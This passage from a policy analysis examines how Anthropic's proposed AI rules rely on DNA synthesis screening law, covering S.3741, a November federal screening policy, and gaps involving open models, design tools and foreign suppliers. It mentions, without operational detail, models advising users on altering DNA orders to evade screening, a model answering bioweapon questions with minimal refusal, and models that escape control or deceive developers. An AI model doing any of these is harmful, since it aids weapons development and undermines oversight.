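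Democrats take control of both houses in January, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has said AI will be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate.

### Self-interest and broken promises

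David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raised the same suspicion that the leading companies want rules to protect their position and keep out new competitors. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks had asked in September why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down.

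The size thresholds partly answer the charge of self-interest, since a start-up below them would have no obligations under Part 1. But a well-funded challenger could cross them long before it made a profit, and the paperwork would cost it relatively more than it costs Anthropic. The proposed speed limits are evidence against the charge, because they would bind the leading companies first and give the rest time to catch up. The October draft is better evidence of self-interest than the plan Sacks attacked, because in it Anthropic was helping to decide when the government could stop Anthropic's own models, and it set a high threshold.

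Amodei says a company slowing down alone has limited value, because "the defection of one company" is enough to endanger the public. Anthropic has still slowed down somewhat on its own. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable ones.

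Other critics doubt that such promises bind the company. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers of a November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited this decision. The critics have a strong case, since Anthropic could withdraw the 14-day wait just as easily. Amodei more or less agreed when he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". Anthropic's reversal on pausing is a good argument for the law he is asking for, and for having someone other than Anthropic write its terms.

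The biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby has pointed out that no US policy requires developers to evaluate their models for biological risk. SB 53 comes closest, but it mainly requires large developers to publish and follow methods they choose themselves. Part 1 would require evaluations only from the largest companies. Anthropic acknowledged that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and suggested adding a threshold based on what a model can do. But unless lawmakers also changed the revenue and spending thresholds, a small company would still not have to test a dangerous model.

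## What does Anthropic leave to biosecurity law, and does the division hold?

Anthropic's proposed duties for AI developers would do nothing about an attacker who uses a small company's model or no AI at all. For those cases, Anthropic relies on biosecurity law. The measure it has backed most publicly is DNA synthesis screening, which suppliers of custom DNA carry out before shipping an order.

### How screening works

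NSCEB's *Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), an issue paper from a US commission on biotechnology, sets out the usual steps in ordering synthetic DNA. A researcher designs a sequence and sends it to a supplier. The supplier, or a firm it hires, checks the sequence for possible dangers, usually by comparing it with known pathogens and toxins, and verifies who the researcher is. The supplier then either makes and ships the DNA or refuses the order, in which case it may alert the authorities.

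Suppliers have to check both whether a sequence matches a pathogen's and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it, because vaccine developers also need pathogen DNA. Records of past orders help investigators trace dangerous orders that pass these checks, including ones that looked harmless individually. Benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, need separate rules because no supplier handles the order.

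*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes synthesis as the point where a digital sequence becomes physical genetic material. A supplier can check the order at that point without knowing whether the customer used Claude, another model or a textbook. The Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* calls synthetic DNA the "highest-leverage chokepoint" because almost every route to engineering a pandemic pathogen depends on it. The institute campaigns for mandatory screening, but its reasoning is sound for engineered pathogens. It doesn't apply to someone who already has a natural sample.

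Suppliers began screening voluntarily in the late 2000s, and in 2009 some of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to set common standards. Screening performed poorly in at least one test, cited in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). Researchers posed as a fictitious organisation with no laboratory, and 36 of 38 suppliers, including 12 of the 13 consortium members tested, shipped them fragments of the 1918 pandemic flu virus.

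### From voluntary checks to a partial rule

Anthropic came to this issue late. Mehta and Hopkins list two Senate bills on gene synthesis from the week before Amodei testified in July 2023. He proposed no changes to biosecurity law in that testimony. His first prominent endorsement of mandatory screening seems to be his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which was out by 26 January 2026, when Frazier assessed its policy ideas in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (2026). *Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology"* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary, discusses screening as a complement to safeguards on AI models.

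Three days after Frazier's article, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S.3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to write rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that make it, to people in the United States. Suppliers would have to check orders against a government list of dangerous sequences and verify that customers are legitimate. They would also need to be able to send information to a shared system for spotting buyers who split an order among several companies. Auditors would test suppliers at random intervals, and a company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000.

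Amodei joined a wider campaign for such a law by signing a letter that GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) dates to 3 June that year. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI also signed, as did executives of DNA companies, Nobel laureates and former security officials. The full text, in Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), asks Congress to require suppliers and machine makers to check sequences and customers, and suppliers to keep records.

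The signatories called the evidence on present-day threats from AI "genuinely mixed" and wrote that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. The list of signatories supports this, since it includes Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil* and is known for his skepticism about the technology.

They wanted Congress to act "this session", but it has not. S.3741 went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists a House bill on the same subject, introduced on 31 August, as still in committee. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published on 12 November, Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan urged the sponsors to merge the two bills and aim to pass the result early in the next Congress. This Congress ends in January,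 after which the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills.

The White House has moved further than Congress. On 5 November it issued a national screening policy, 15 months after the deadline in an executive order by President Trump. Severance and Jordan explain that anyone who receives federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with a tool verified by the standards agency NIST. It must also confirm who its customers are, report flagged orders to the authorities, and keep its records for at least eight years. A certified benchtop machine must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

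The policy takes full effect in October 2027. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* notes that the Biden administration's framework would have introduced the 50-nucleotide standard in October 2026. The replacement therefore delays that standard by about a year, though it adds outside verification and stronger penalties.

The policy's main weakness is that it does not apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. By one estimate, a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, relays further doubts. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he was unsure whether NIST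 would get the money to do its part.

### The biology chapter of Anthropic's framework

Part 2 of the June framework treats screening as one measure among many. Anthropic arranges its biology proposals in three layers:

- **Prevention** would make it harder to get materials and expertise. Besides screening, governments would update laboratory safety rules, extend them to privately funded research, vet people who work with the most dangerous pathogens, and put more intelligence and police resources into finding would-be attackers.
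- **Detection** would rely on surveillance that can pick up any pathogen, including ones nobody is looking for, and on forensic laboratories that can trace an attack to its source.
- **Preparedness** would include stockpiles of reusable respirators for essential workers, cleaner air in places such as hospitals and transit hubs, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, and factories that can quickly make new vaccines.

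The reasoning is that a released pathogen can keep spreading without further effort by the attacker, and that governments cannot build these defences in the middle of a crisis. Most of the defences would also help against natural outbreaks, so they are worth having even if Anthropic is wrong about the risk from AI. Gronvall, too, wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness alongside screening.

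However, Part 2 is much less developed than Part 1. Anthropic calls its proposals there "priorities and directions rather than finished policy designs" and attaches no budgets to them. It covers screening in a single sentence, which omits the record-keeping that Amodei had endorsed in the open letter. Anthropic does go further than the letter in one respect, by asking suppliers to screen for "predicted" hazards as well as known ones.

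The two parts divide the work between developers and biosecurity agencies. Developers test their models for dangerous biological abilities, limit misuse and protect the weights from theft. Biosecurity agencies govern materials and laboratories, and respond to outbreaks. Anthropic calls the developers' duties the "upstream end" of the defence and Part 2 "the societal complement".

Anthropic also wants governments and AI developers to exchange intelligence about threats, with legal protection for companies that share what they know, including with each other. But the framework doesn't clearly require a developer to report a customer it catches trying to make a weapon. The incidents developers must report within 15 days are theft of or tampering with a model's weights, actual harm, and certain cases in which a model escapes control or deceives its developer. The November policy is stricter for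 certified DNA suppliers, who will have to report flagged orders whether or not anyone has been harmed.

### Two attackers

The first case is a novice with independent means who uses a chatbot and plans to order DNA by mail. Claude's classifiers are meant to stop this person, who may then switch to a model without safeguards. The plan still requires DNA, so a supplier that screens properly has a second chance to stop it. The division makes sense in this case because the supplier's check works even when every AI developer has failed to stop the person.

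But American law does not currently require that check. The November policy covers researchers with federal grants, who mostly work in institutions that already supervise them. It does not cover private buyers working alone. Suppliers that serve both groups may screen everyone, as Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes. Severance and Jordan reply that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost. S.3741 would close this gap for sales within the United States.

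Model safeguards and DNA screening are also not fully independent, because a model that helps with the biology may also help with ordering the DNA. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Letter to Prevent AI-Developed Biological Weapons*, a repost of Wired's report, quotes a warning that models can advise people on altering an order so that screening is less likely to catch it. As an invented example, suppose that safeguards stop 90 of 100 would-be attackers and screening stops eight of the remaining ten, so two get past both. If advice from a model means that screening stops only five of those ten, five get through. Weak safeguards on models can therefore make DNA screening less effective, so governments cannot treat either one as a replacement for the other.

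A state-linked laboratory that already holds pathogens is a much harder case. It may not need to order DNA, and if it does, it can present itself to a supplier as a genuine research institution. American biosafety rules do not apply to it, and the government that should supervise it may be its sponsor. Anthropic's own controls are also weaker here. In three of the five cases from its September threat report, the classifiers let most of the work through.

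Prevention largely fails against this laboratory on both sides of the division. That leaves intelligence, the ability to trace an attack, and preparedness, all of which Part 2 covers. Sharing intelligence matters most here, because each side holds evidence the other lacks. An AI company can see what a scientist asked its model but, as Gregory Koblentz argued about the five cases, cannot tell from this whether the work belongs to a weapons programme. A government may know who funds the laboratory and what else it does. Anthropic would leave developers free to decide whether to pass on what they see, which is a real weakness.

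### Models and suppliers outside the rules

Open models are the largest gap on the developers' side. U.S. Congress (2025) published follow-up questions to a hearing where Anthropic's Jack Clark testified about R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In Anthropic's tests, R1 answered questions about biological weapons with minimal refusal, even when the intent was clearly malicious. Anthropic asked Congress to give CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, permanent legal authority so that it could evaluate both foreign and American models. Officials could learn from such tests how dangerous a model is, but testing would not remove copies from people's computers. Restricting access to a model already in use, the strongest remedy in Part 1, would not remove them either.

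Part 1 also exempts small developers, but S.3741 has no comparable exemption for small DNA suppliers. This is a good reason to want both laws, because an order placed with a small supplier would still be checked even if nobody had tested the AI model used to prepare it.

Biological design tools, which are specialised AI models that work with biological data instead of ordinary language, fit the division least well. Zakaria and colleagues describe how researchers used one family of these tools, Evo, to design working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. A university group that builds such a tool would fall outside Part 1, however capable the tool is, because the group has neither the revenue nor the research budget to qualify. Part 2 mentions AI-assisted design tools only as one reason to update old laboratory rules. By contrast, the Harvard report *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall,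 McQuade and colleagues, 2026) makes recommendations on biological data and biological AI tools that are separate from those on general-purpose models and DNA screening.

If nobody governs the tools, screening has to catch what people make with them, and it is poorly suited to that. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* explains that most screening systems compare orders with databases of known threats, so they become less reliable when AI redesigns a sequence while keeping its dangerous function. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* also describes current American safeguards as ill-equipped for AI-enabled threats and calls for several layers of defence.

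Even supporters of screening concede much of this. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security, welcomed the November policy. But a day later, Monrad and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that new techniques had made gene-length screening insufficient on its own. They are working on better software and checks for shorter sequences, and said they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped working well enough.

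Still, the objection is weaker for novices than for experts, because someone who depends on a chatbot is more likely to copy a known pathogen, where screening works best, than to invent a new one. S.3741 would also address some of the problem by requiring officials to review the rules at least every two years and by funding research on predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does. These points make a decent case for passing the law now and improving the technology afterwards, though the mandate would not be a complete defence.

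Foreign suppliers are another difficulty. According to Zakaria and colleagues, only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, or about 10%, have publicly identifiable screening. The Institute for Progress thinks roughly 80% must screen to reduce the risk meaningfully. The real gap may be smaller, because some suppliers may screen without advertising it and the largest probably handle a disproportionate share of orders.

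American law can reach some of these companies through their customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US customers make 30–40% of DNA purchases, and that a rule for every company that sells to them could cover about half of global orders. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* also favours rules for every company that sells to US customers. However, a supplier could screen only its American orders, and an attacker abroad could buy from one with no American customers. The European Union's proposed Biotech Act would help by requiring screening, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue, but lawmakers are not expected to adopt it before 2027.

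### Who carries the burden

The AI executives who signed the letter about DNA suppliers were asking Congress to regulate someone else's industry. Geoff Ralston, an investor who also signed, told Wired that AI companies with biology models should screen their own users too. Anthropic can reasonably reply that, a week after the letter, it published a framework whose first half would regulate Anthropic itself. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, whose leaders also signed, can't rely on that reply.

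It also does not fully answer Ralston's point. Part 1 would require developers to test models and report on their safeguards, but not to verify who uses a model's biological abilities. The signatories want the law to require DNA suppliers to verify their customers. Anthropic voluntarily checks some of its users through trusted access, and could stop at any time.

Suppliers object to the cost of compliance. Quartz, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported opponents' arguments that deciding which sequences are dangerous is subjective and that compliance could burden smaller companies. Mehta and Hopkins share part of this concern, since large suppliers can absorb the costs more easily and may gain from rules that small rivals struggle to meet. Several executives of Twist Bioscience, a leading DNA maker, signed the open letter. They have a commercial interest in the outcome, although that does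 not make them wrong.

Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026) reply in *Competitive Compliance* that free software has cut the cost of screening considerably, and that a mandate would stop careless suppliers from undercutting those that already pay for checks. They also cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Any such ratio depends heavily on the assumed likelihood of an attack, so the availability of free software is the stronger argument. S.3741 would offer suppliers technical help when screening results are unclear, exempt plainly harmless products from customer checks and allow faster review for established institutions. These provisions should keep the burden modest, although much would depend on how the Commerce Department wrote the rules.

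Trusted access raises a different concern, which is who should vet users. Anthropic now decides which biologists may use its most capable models for sensitive work, which resembles issuing a public licence. A biologist it turns away could lose a valuable research tool, and no biosecurity law sets the criteria or guarantees an appeal. Anthropic can fairly reply that no agency offers to do the vetting and that the alternatives are to give access to everyone or to no one.

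DNA suppliers were in a similar position. They began vetting customers under their own rules in the 2000s, received voluntary federal guidance in 2010, and will now follow standards that NIST writes and tests. A similar arrangement could work for AI models, with the government setting the criteria and companies applying them. In its chapter on cyberattacks, Anthropic asks the government to help developers design vetting and user verification for powerful hacking tools that defenders need. It makes no such request for biology, where it does some of its most consequential vetting.
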